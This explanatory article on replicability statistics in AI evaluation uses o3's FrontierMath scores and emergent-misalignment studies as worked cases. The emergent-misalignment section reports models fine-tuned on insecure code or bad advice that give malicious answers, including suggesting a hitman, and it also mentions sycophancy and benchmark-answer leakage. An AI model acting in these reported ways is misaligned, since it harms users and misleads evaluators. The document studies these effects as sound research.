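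| Classifying sentiment: AE-SCL-SR against MSDA | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Word similarity: word2vec against GloVe | 12 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The guarantee for Fisher's figures does not hold in the last two rows, because those datasets overlap. The 12 sentiment comparisons use four test sets three times each, and one of the word-similarity datasets is the union of two others. Bonferroni's count of six is the one to use for both rows.

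MIMICK scored higher than CHAR→TAG in only 13 of the 23 languages tested, so the figure of 16 for tagging is weaker support for MIMICK than it seems. CHAR→TAG scored higher in seven of the 11 languages with p-values below 0.05. Dror and colleagues list six languages in which MIMICK outperforms CHAR→TAG according to the Holm procedure, but MIMICK scored lower in three of these (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian), by 3.4 points in Tamil.

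The paper defines its null hypothesis as "A is no better than B", which requires p-values that are small only when A scores higher. The published tagging p-values are small when either model scores higher. None of the 23 is above 0.49, which suggests that each is a one-sided p-value for whichever model scored higher. If so, the p-value for "MIMICK is better" should be 1 − p in the ten languages where MIMICK scored lower. With that change, MIMICK has a simple count of 4 and CHAR→TAG has 7, while Bonferroni and Fisher each give a count of 3 for both models. If the published p-values are two-sided instead, Fisher's count is 4 for each model. The data therefore support an advantage for MIMICK in a few languages and for CHAR→TAG in a few others, but neither model has a replicated advantage across most of the 23.

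The word-similarity table has a similar but smaller problem, because one of the six datasets that the Holm procedure marks, YP-130, favours GloVe. This doesn't affect the Mate results, since Mate scored higher in every genre.

An analysis that ignores the direction of an effect can count two labs with opposite results as a replication, which is a worse mistake for a replication claim than a miscount. An analyst can prevent this by testing each direction separately, as Djordjilović and colleagues do.

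### Many datasets are not many labs

When an AI lab compares models A and B on 20 varied benchmarks, Dror and colleagues' method can establish that A is better on, for example, at least 12 of them. That makes it unlikely that A's advantage comes from one odd benchmark. But the lab uses its own scaffold and often its own grader throughout, so even finding that A is better on all 20 can't rule out the (1,0) case.

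The formulas also work for labs, with one p-value from each lab instead of each dataset. If the seven p-values in the Mate example had come from seven independent labs, they would show that A was better in at least five. But it is hard to get p-values from several labs for the same comparison.

The count also depends on how a lab divides the data. A lab could split one large benchmark into ten subjects and report ten "replications". Dror and colleagues consider their analysis useful mainly when the datasets come from different languages or domains. For datasets that could just as well be combined into one, they think it is more appropriate to test whether at least one has an effect.

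### Do AI evaluators correct for multiple tests?

Dror and colleagues hoped their framework would encourage researchers to test on more datasets, perhaps with hundreds of comparisons per study. Benchmarks have multiplied since then, but statistical practice has improved less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, wrote that the literature on model evaluations had largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks. They found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most had no test results to correct for multiple comparisons.

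Papers in neighbouring fields test for significance more often but still frequently omit the correction for multiple comparisons. *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* (yom-tov.info, 2025) reports one researcher's informal check of 64 papers from SIGIR 2025, an information retrieval conference. Of the 63 papers that made multiple comparisons, 25 tested for significance, and only two of those (8%) corrected for the number of tests. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 71 studies of methods for training classifiers when one category is rare. Of these, 27 used a corrected procedure, 19 ran pairwise tests without correction and 19 ran no test.

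Correcting for multiple comparisons matters even for a short leaderboard. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six pairwise tests found at least one false difference in 19% of runs without correction and in 4% with a Bonferroni correction.

Some language-model papers from 2025 and 2026 do correct, and sometimes the correction changes their conclusions:

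- *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, ranks nine models on the exam-style benchmark MMLU and applies Holm to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking are then indistinguishable.
- *ProactBench* (2026) tests 36 correlations between benchmarks. One of its own measures correlates significantly with three of six existing benchmarks before correction, and with none after Holm. All three correlations survive the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.
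- *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compares models' exam scores when the prompt assigns them different personas. Five of 720 differences are significant, and two remain after correction.
- *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tests whether models flag an error more readily when its text appears under a different role. The effect is significant in ten of 12 combinations of model and task before correction and in nine after it, so the main finding stands.

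These individual examples don't show how common correction has become. Official guidance doesn't always cover correction. For example, the 2026 guide to automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

Researchers who correct for multiple testing still have to decide which tests to group together. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of sycophancy (models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear), applies the Holm correction to three groupings of its tests, and one result is significant under some groupings but not others. The paper settles on a narrow group that leaves out repeat tests of a hypothesis, arguing that a correction should not "punish a hypothesis for being replicated". That is reasonable, because testing the same claim again does not add a chance to find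 a different one. A partial conjunction test instead uses the repeat as evidence. But researchers who choose the grouping after seeing the results can choose the one that favours them.

The thesis *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) describes a way to abuse Holm's correction, whose thresholds become stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Someone whose new algorithm is significantly worse than the best existing one can add more algorithms to the comparison until the difference is no longer significant, then claim that the new one is as good. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the list of comparisons beforehand and not treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equality.

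### Testing many comparisons in several labs

Dror and colleagues' count covers one pair of algorithms at a time. An analyst with hundreds of comparisons from several labs also has to control the false discovery rate, and loses much of the power to detect real effects, especially when the claim requires an effect in every lab. Tran and Leung, who introduce the ParFilter method in *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies*, simulated four studies that all had a real effect. For a single hypothesis, the partial conjunction test had 89% power to detect an effect in at least three of the studies, but only 37% power to detect one in all four. When they tested many hypotheses together with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the power to detect an effect in all four fell rapidly towards zero.

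ParFilter recovers some of this power by using each study to screen hypotheses for the others. Suppose five labs each make the same 1,000 comparisons, and the analyst wants to find those that hold in all five, at a false discovery rate of 5%. The suggested set-up keeps a comparison for the first lab only if its p-value is at most 0.01 in each of the other four. If 30 comparisons remain, the analyst corrects the first lab's p-values for roughly 30 tests instead of 1,000. The analyst repeats this for every lab and counts a finding as replicated only if it passes the corrected test in all five. The method extends Bogomolov and Heller's procedures for two studies to any number, and it can also test weaker claims, such as that a finding holds in at least three of five labs.

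ParFilter can also use outside information about which hypotheses are promising. For AI models, this might be the gap between two models' release dates, if a larger gap makes a real difference more likely. The analyst gives promising comparisons a more lenient threshold and others a stricter one. In simulations with 5,000 hypotheses, two studies and very informative outside data, ParFilter found over ten percentage points more of the replicated effects than the next best method, except when the effects were weakest. With uninformative data, another method, AdaFilter, found more, but AdaFilter's false discovery rate exceeded the 5% target in the simulations with five studies.

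Unlike the empirical Bayes methods, ParFilter is proven to control the false discovery rate for any number of hypotheses. A stricter version does so even when the comparisons within each lab depend on one another, as they do when the same model appears in many pairs. Both versions require the labs to be independent. In simulations in *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies*, ParFilter exceeded its permitted error rate when the correlation between studies was moderate or high.

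## OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, scored differently by two labs

Two labs can report very different results for what looks like the same model on the same benchmark. The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, and uses it to test models. Many of the problems take a specialist hours or days. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, then unreleased, had solved over 25% of them in "aggressive test time settings". It said every model then available scored below 2%, according to the transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that it scored about 10% when Epoch tested it.

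### Why the scores differed

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power per answer, or different problems. OpenAI probably ran an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch ran a later set of 290.

The gap is too large to be luck. With sets of that size, a difference of 15 points is about four standard errors.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap either. A score of 10% on Epoch's set is about 29 problems. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, that would be only 16% of OpenAI's set. Epoch's set left out ten problems that it had made public, but solving all ten of those as well would raise the figure only to 22%. (This assumes that Epoch had not dropped any of the 180 in the meantime.)

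The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested both versions of o3. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model, with less computing power available to it. The December version scored 76% on the puzzles with low computing power and 88% with high. The released version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. These figures don't show how much the change of model mattered on FrontierMath, because the settings differed and OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the puzzle dataset.

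Differences in elicitation could account for the whole gap. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3, which matched Epoch's later one. The December model therefore produced both scores in OpenAI's own tests, presumably under different settings.

A similar gap appeared for o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt with a Python tool, and called the numbers provisional. Epoch, which also lets models run Python, measured about 11%. A change of model is a less likely explanation here, because OpenAI published its score the day it released o3-mini.

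### OpenAI's access to the answers

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to most of them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Fortune (2025) reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding, and that an associate director of Epoch apologised.

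In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train models on the problems. Epoch also planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, but was still finalising that set after the o3 announcement.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but a second lab can't rule this out by testing o3 on the same problems, because leaked answers would raise the score in both labs. A better test would compare o3's scores on problems whose answers OpenAI has with its scores on problems whose answers OpenAI doesn't have.

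Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later made that comparison for GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. OpenAI had the answers to 28 of the 48 problems. The model solved eight problems across two runs, including five of the 20 whose answers OpenAI did not have. It solved 25% of those 20 problems and 11% of the other 28, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. However, eight solved problems are too few to exclude a small leak, and the comparison doesn't cover o3.

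### FrontierMath today

The 2025 scores come from a version of FrontierMath that has since been corrected. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). In June, Epoch released a corrected version, with 135 problems fixed and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). OpenAI and Epoch had both tested o3 on the flawed version, so agreement between their scores would not have revealed the errors.

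Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, then took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 for the company's new model, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Earlier that month, Epoch announced FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 problems that were still unsolved in August (Epoch AI's *AI in math*). The corrected version of the older benchmark remains in use, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

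### The verdict depends on the claim

Whether Epoch's test replicated OpenAI's result depends on the claim. The table gives approximate one-sided p-values for four claims, taking OpenAI's score as 45 of 180 problems and Epoch's as 29 of 290. The last row assumes a rival model that scores 2% in each lab. The "at least one lab" column doubles the smaller p-value to correct for testing in two labs, and the "both labs" column uses the larger p-value.

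| Claim about o3 | OpenAI | Epoch | True in at least one lab | True in both labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 20% | 0.06 | nearly 1 | 0.12 | nearly 1 |
| Scores above 15% | below 0.001 | 0.99 | below 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Scores above 5% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Beats a model that scores 2% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The second lab's result does not support the claim that o3 "scores above 20%", and OpenAI's result is only borderline evidence for it, because a model that solves 20% of such problems on average would solve 45 or more out of 180 about 6% of the time. OpenAI's result strongly supports "scores above 15%", but the second lab's result does not support it at all. Both results support "scores above 5%".

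An analyst who sees the scores first can therefore produce either verdict by moving the threshold. The labs have to specify the claim before seeing the scores, including which version of o3 it covers. Epoch never tested the December model, so it has no score for a claim about that version.

The finding "beats earlier models" may hold in both labs, but the evidence is less clear than the last row suggests. Fortune attributes the rival models' scores of less than 2% to Epoch. OpenAI may therefore have compared o3 under its own settings with rivals under Epoch's, which would exaggerate o3's lead. OpenAI's lower score for o3, about 10%, would still be well above 2%.

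TechRepublic reported that o3 scored higher than o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, in Epoch's own tests. With 290 problems, that lead would be statistically significant only if o1 scored about 6% or less, unless Epoch compared the two models problem by problem, which can detect smaller differences.

The claim also has to name the models o3 is compared with. Candid.Technology notes that o3-mini, which came out before o3, scored higher than o3 in Epoch's tests. OpenAI's published figures show the same order, with over 32% for o3-mini and over 25% for o3, although the settings may have differed. So o3 could beat o1 in both labs without beating every earlier model in either.

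Comparative claims often hold up better than scores when a test changes. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, every model's score rose but the ranking stayed similar. A ranking can still change if the test set is small. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) tracked changes to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Astra stayed first on Tier 4 at 97.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back, so Fable was ahead of Sol at first, then behind, then level. Tier 4 now has only 41 private problems, so each of these changes amounts to between one and four problems.

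Analysis choices can have the same effect. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt. Some models had been tested on the same prompt more than once, and switching between two reasonable rules for merging those results changed four of the eight scores. The paper also resampled the prompts thousands of times to see whether the ranking held. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%, so a second lab would have a good chance of confirming which model was worst, but not which was best.

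### When one lab is enough

A claim that a model can do something is true if at least one form of elicitation works. A lab that finds one has proved the claim, even if another lab fails with a weaker scaffold or a smaller budget. If both labs had tested the same version of o3 on the same problems, scores of 25% and 10% would mean that the model could solve at least 25% of them.

For such claims, the right test is whether the effect is present in at least one lab, which replicability analysis normally treats as too lenient. This matters most for dangerous capabilities. If one lab gets a model to break into a well-defended computer system and another doesn't, an attacker can copy the first lab's method. Requiring success in both labs would let the less skilled lab decide whether the model counts as dangerous. (Claims that a model can't do something, or rarely does it, have the reverse problem.)

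The demonstration has to be sound, however, and leaked answers, grading errors and luck are common reasons it isn't. A second lab can check for all three with new problems, its own grader and fresh runs. It should keep the first lab's scaffold and computing budget, because changing either would test a different claim. If the output is a proof or working code, the second lab only needs to check the output and needn't run the model.

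Luck is a particular concern when a lab tries many settings and reports the best score. According to Forlini, OpenAI says on its launch page for Astra that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum is a reasonable way to measure capability, but the best score from several noisy runs tends to be too high. If a model solves 80% of 41 problems on average at each of five settings, the best score from one run at each setting could average up to 7 percentage points higher. Running the winning setting once more would give an unbiased score.

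One outside lab can also test several forms of elicitation. The ARC Prize Foundation ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. It scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do, but the lower one is more useful for comparing it with models that ran on the same software.

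The at-least-one-lab test is the wrong test for claims about typical performance, the product customers receive, or which of two models is better. A customer who bought o3 in April 2025 had little use for a score that required a different model and more computing power. Such claims need results from both labs, or a random-lab model if they are meant to cover labs that have not run the benchmark.

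### What a failure in the second lab means

A result that is "present in lab A, absent in lab B" can mean that the effect is absent under lab B's conditions, or that lab B had too little power to detect it, for example because it ran too few problems. Epoch ran enough problems to rule out a true rate of 20% for o3 under its settings, since its result is compatible with a rate of roughly 7% to 14%. If Epoch had run only 20 problems and o3 had solved two, the score would still have been 10%, but the true rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

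Adding problems doesn't help if the test stops the model before it can finish. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem from 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to a million, because models were increasingly reaching it. An o3 run that hit the old limit could have counted as a failure even if the model would have solved the problem with more tokens. The share of runs that hit the limit would show how much it affected o3's score.

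Technical faults can also look like inability. Epoch tested Grok 4, a model from xAI, on the 48 private Tier 4 problems and reported a score of 2%, or one problem solved. Connection errors affected eight other problems, which Epoch generally had to mark as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, its score would have been 19%.

Labs could separate most of these explanations by reporting a few details with each score.

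| Detail to report | Explanation it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning setting | The labs tested different models |
| Result for each problem | One lab had easier problems, or too few |
| Attempts per problem, and how the lab combined them | One lab counted the best of several attempts |
| Prompt, scaffold and tools | One lab gave the model more help |
| Token limit, and share of runs that hit it or crashed | The model ran out of budget or suffered a technical fault |
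| Version of the benchmark and the grader | The labs marked the same answer differently |

With results for each problem, Epoch could have calculated the released o3's score on OpenAI's 180 problems without rerunning the model. The effects of scaffold and budget are harder to separate, because one lab would have to rerun the model several times, changing one setting at a time until its score matched the other lab's.

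These details matter more for some tests than others. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 39% on that benchmark with a public scaffold and 61% with an internal one.

Labs' scores agree much more closely on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no tools. Epoch AI compared its scores for eight models from different companies with scores the companies had published or endorsed. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. The standard errors of 2 to 3 points are large enough to hide a modest exaggeration by any one company, but not a gap like the one for o3.

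Many reports leave out even basic information. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a standard summary sheet. When they filled it in for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, they could not identify the metric for six of the 11 capability benchmarks. The sheet links each score to its benchmark, metric and prompting method. It has no dedicated field for the scaffold, token limit or number of runs, so a completed sheet for o3 might not have explained the gap between the two labs' scores.

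Complete reporting also helps only if other labs can still run the model. Four of the eight models in Sarkar's study became unavailable within ten weeks of the measurements. The December version of o3 never went on sale, so Epoch could not have repeated OpenAI's test even with a full list of settings.

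## Emergent misalignment, one safety finding tested by many groups

Only two labs' scores could be compared for o3 on FrontierMath, but many more groups have tested emergent misalignment. This can occur when developers fine-tune a language model, meaning they train a finished model further on a small dataset. If the dataset teaches one narrow harmful habit, the model may also start to misbehave on unrelated questions. In the *Nature* article *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extend their February 2025 preprint on the effect.

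### The original experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. When a user complained about their husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman.

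To measure this, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate GPT-4o model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how harmless it was) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

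Three control models did not show similar behaviour. One was trained on secure code, and another was trained to comply with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but the requests in its training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intent implied by the training answers.

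Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% rate comes from eight questions the original team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team had preregistered (fixed in advance), the rate was 6%.

### The follow-up tests

Turner and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They fine-tuned chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. According to Betley and colleagues, the misalignment rate reached 40%.

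*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by OpenAI's own team of Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), used the original coding requests with newly generated answers. The team also generated bad advice in eight domains, from health to car maintenance. Their grader was stricter than the original, counting malicious or illegal suggestions but not, for example, a wish for more power. They found broad misalignment after training on insecure code or bad advice, and none after training on the corresponding correct answers.

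In 2026, Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect with Turner and colleagues' financial advice dataset. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets.

| Study | Model | Training data | Questions | Grader | Result |
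|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | insecure code | 8 selected | GPT-4o | 20% misaligned, 0% before fine-tuning |
| Turner and colleagues | open models up to 32 billion parameters | three kinds of bad advice | same 8 | language model, same cut-offs | up to 40% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | new insecure code, eight kinds of bad advice | 44 of the original team's | GPT-4o, stricter rules | misaligned after harmful data, not after correct data |
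| Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o | insecure code | same 8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 (their main grader) | 7.5%, against 0.2% after secure code |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models | insecure code | 240 new sentence openings | Claude Haiku 4.5 | consistent effect in 2 of 12 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models | bad medical advice | same 240 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | effect in 12 of 12 |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | risky financial advice | same 8 | GPT-4o-mini | sharp rise |
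| Domingues and colleagues | 8 open models | insecure code | same 8 | Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini | 0% on average |
| Domingues and colleagues | 8 open models | incorrect financial advice | same 8 | Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini | 18% on average |

### The effect replicated, its size did not

The finding that the effect exists in GPT-4o has replicated. Schreiber and Goldstein's gap between 7.5% and 0.2% is more than seven standard errors if each of the roughly 800 answers per model is treated as independent. This overstates the evidence because the answers respond to only eight questions, so a more cautious analysis counts each question once. The insecure-code model had a lower average alignment score than the secure-code model on all eight, by 2 to 32 points. If each question were equally likely to favour either model, the probability that all eight would favour the secure-code model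 is 1 in 256, a p-value of 0.004.

The replication is more convincing because the later groups changed the materials. Schreiber and Goldstein used their own 240 prompts, each a sentence for the model to finish. GPT-4o's average alignment score on them was 77 out of 100 after training on insecure code and 90 after training on secure code. Wang and colleagues changed the training answers and the grading rules. So a flaw in the original eight questions or the original grader can't account for the whole effect.

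Other follow-ups changed much less. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses Turner and colleagues' exact grader prompts and the usual cut-offs, so any mistake in them would also affect its results. In *Position*, a critique of research on humanlike misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found that many studies of emergent misalignment give the grader leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful". A grader with that bias could raise the measured rate of misalignment in every study that uses it, although a matched control would show some of the bias.

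New materials can also reveal a change that the old ones miss. Domingues and colleagues' insecure-code models gave an average of 0% misaligned answers on the original eight questions. But on a new test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, their rate of discriminatory answers rose, on average, by 18% of the distance between its starting point and 100%.

The misalignment rate itself has not replicated. Two groups ran the same GPT-4o experiment on the same eight questions, and one got a rate of 20% while the other got 7.5%. Differences in grading could explain much of this gap. Gupta and colleagues re-scored a single set of answers with different grader models and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the cut-off counts, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

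They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless data. 5.9% of its coherent answers were graded as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet-themed answers. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence of emergent misalignment unless the lab also reports a control.

As with FrontierMath, a comparative claim held up better than the scores. Training on bad advice caused more misalignment than training on insecure code in tests by Wang, Schreiber and Goldstein, and Domingues. This difference may have little to do with the subject matter, however. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting advice as short programs with the same content. The effect fell by 52.5% on average.

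### Rival explanations

Researchers agree much less about the cause. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns inside GPT-4o that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, and found one they call a "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it improved the misaligned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models and could also use them to lower misalignment or raise it, to rates as high as 62%. A second group's results therefore support the claim that such patterns can control the behaviour.

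That doesn't establish that one shared pattern causes the effect in every case. Li, Dai and colleagues computed a "misalignment direction", the average internal difference associated with misaligned answers, for models trained on different datasets. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

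Rao and colleagues could not consistently reproduce the internal signs that Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment. They also examined reports that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment. In their first runs, 40 good examples were enough to reverse it, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

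Studies also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues concluded from their training curves that it would not be a simple fix. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it avoided misalignment in five of seven affected training runs while the model kept at least 90% of the skill it was supposed to learn. But they called a stopping point safe if the difference from the secure-code control was not statistically significant, so they could have missed a small real difference. When they used prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, one early-stopped model, Qwen3-235B, gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 21% to 27% for its control.

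Replicating the behaviour doesn't favour any of these explanations over the others, because they all predict it. To replicate a finding about the cause, a second lab would have to repeat the intervention, such as weakening the persona pattern, and get the same change.

### Counting models instead of labs

The replication count depends on what we treat as a study. All three groups in the table that fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code found the effect, while two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models showed it.

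Schreiber and Goldstein trained 11 of the 12 models twice on each dataset, with different random seeds, and called the effect consistent only if it was significant both times. This is a small replication test with the two training runs as the studies. Their p-values are two-sided, so halving them gives one-sided values when the effect goes in the predicted direction. The last column below shows the larger of the two one-sided values for each model.

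| Model | First run, two-sided p | Second run, two-sided p | Larger one-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.0005 |
| Qwen3-235B | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.0005 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.051 | below 0.001 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.192 | below 0.001 | 0.096 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 0.205 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.057 | 0.038 (opposite direction) | 0.98 |

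With one-sided tests, Llama-3.1-70B also passes, and the count rises to three. It falls back to two after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the 11 models, because the third-smallest p-value is above the 0.014 threshold. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fails clearly, because its two runs show effects in opposite directions.

Two affected models are enough to reject the no-replicability null, so even the discouraging count meets the "at least two" standard. But meeting that standard is little evidence of how common the effect is, which is what someone about to fine-tune a thirteenth model wants to know. The count should be of models if the claim is about language models in general, and of labs if it is about GPT-4o.

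The share also depends heavily on the training data. After bad medical advice, all 12 models were misaligned. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, which averaged over 13 datasets, seven of eight models became clearly worse and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. (They suspect that their fine-tuning method reached too little of that model's unusual architecture.)

The models also don't behave like random draws from one population. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiment, only models with more than 200 billion parameters were consistently affected. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters.

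A model that shows no misalignment in one lab may show it under different conditions. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, misalignment rose in all their insecure-code models, including some that had shown none before. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment, while the model kept nearly all of its skill at writing insecure code. A lab that used a low learning rate could therefore miss the effect in every model it tested, so testing 12 models in one lab is no substitute for testing in a second lab.

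### One hypothesis leaves no prior to estimate

The empirical Bayes method estimates its prior from a large batch of hypotheses. "Insecure code makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned" is only one hypothesis, so it provides little basis for estimating that prior.

Running the method anyway can make replication look certain when neither lab's result is significant. Suppose two labs each get a z-score of 1.6, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.055, and the analyst borrows the curves from the worked diabetes example. On those curves, a z-score of 1.6 is 1.35 times as likely with a real effect as without one. The configuration (1,1) therefore fits the data 1.35 × 1.35, or about 1.8, times as well as (0,0), and also better than (1,0) or (0,1). In each round, the estimation algorithm averages the probabilities across hypotheses and uses the result as its next prior. With only one hypothesis, that average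 is just the hypothesis's own probabilities, so each round counts the same evidence again and the prior for (1,1) climbs towards 100%.

An analyst could take a prior from elsewhere, but would have to defend it, and the result would no longer be empirical Bayes. Domingues and colleagues' 104 combinations of model and dataset come closer to a usable batch, but no second lab has run the same combinations, and the 13 for each model are related.

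Empirical Bayes analysis is unnecessary when two independent labs test one preregistered claim. The claim has replicated if both labs get a one-sided p-value below 0.05 in the predicted direction. This larger-p-value test has a false positive rate of at most 5% and requires no prior or correction for multiple hypotheses.

The original study doesn't fit this description well. According to Li, Dai and colleagues, Betley's team discovered the effect by accident, so the hypothesis came from the data. One solution, following Heller and colleagues' treatment of the weak diabetes screen, is to use the first study only as the source of the hypothesis and test it in two later ones. Those could be the studies by Wang's team and by Schreiber and Goldstein.

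The p-values would still depend on what counts as an observation. The p-value of 0.004 from eight questions shows that these two fine-tuned models differ, but fine-tuning again might give a different result. Wang and colleagues trained three models on each dataset. If all three insecure-code models scored worse than all three secure-code models, the chance of that ordering without a real effect would be one in 20, or 0.05. That is borderline evidence, however many answers the six models gave. Training more models would strengthen it far more than collecting more answers.

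### Unpublished failures

The two-lab test also assumes that the labs were chosen before anyone saw their results. Suppose an effect doesn't exist, 40 groups test for it, and only those with a p-value below 0.05 publish. Even if every group's statistics are flawless, two will publish on average, and there is a 60% chance of at least two published "replications".

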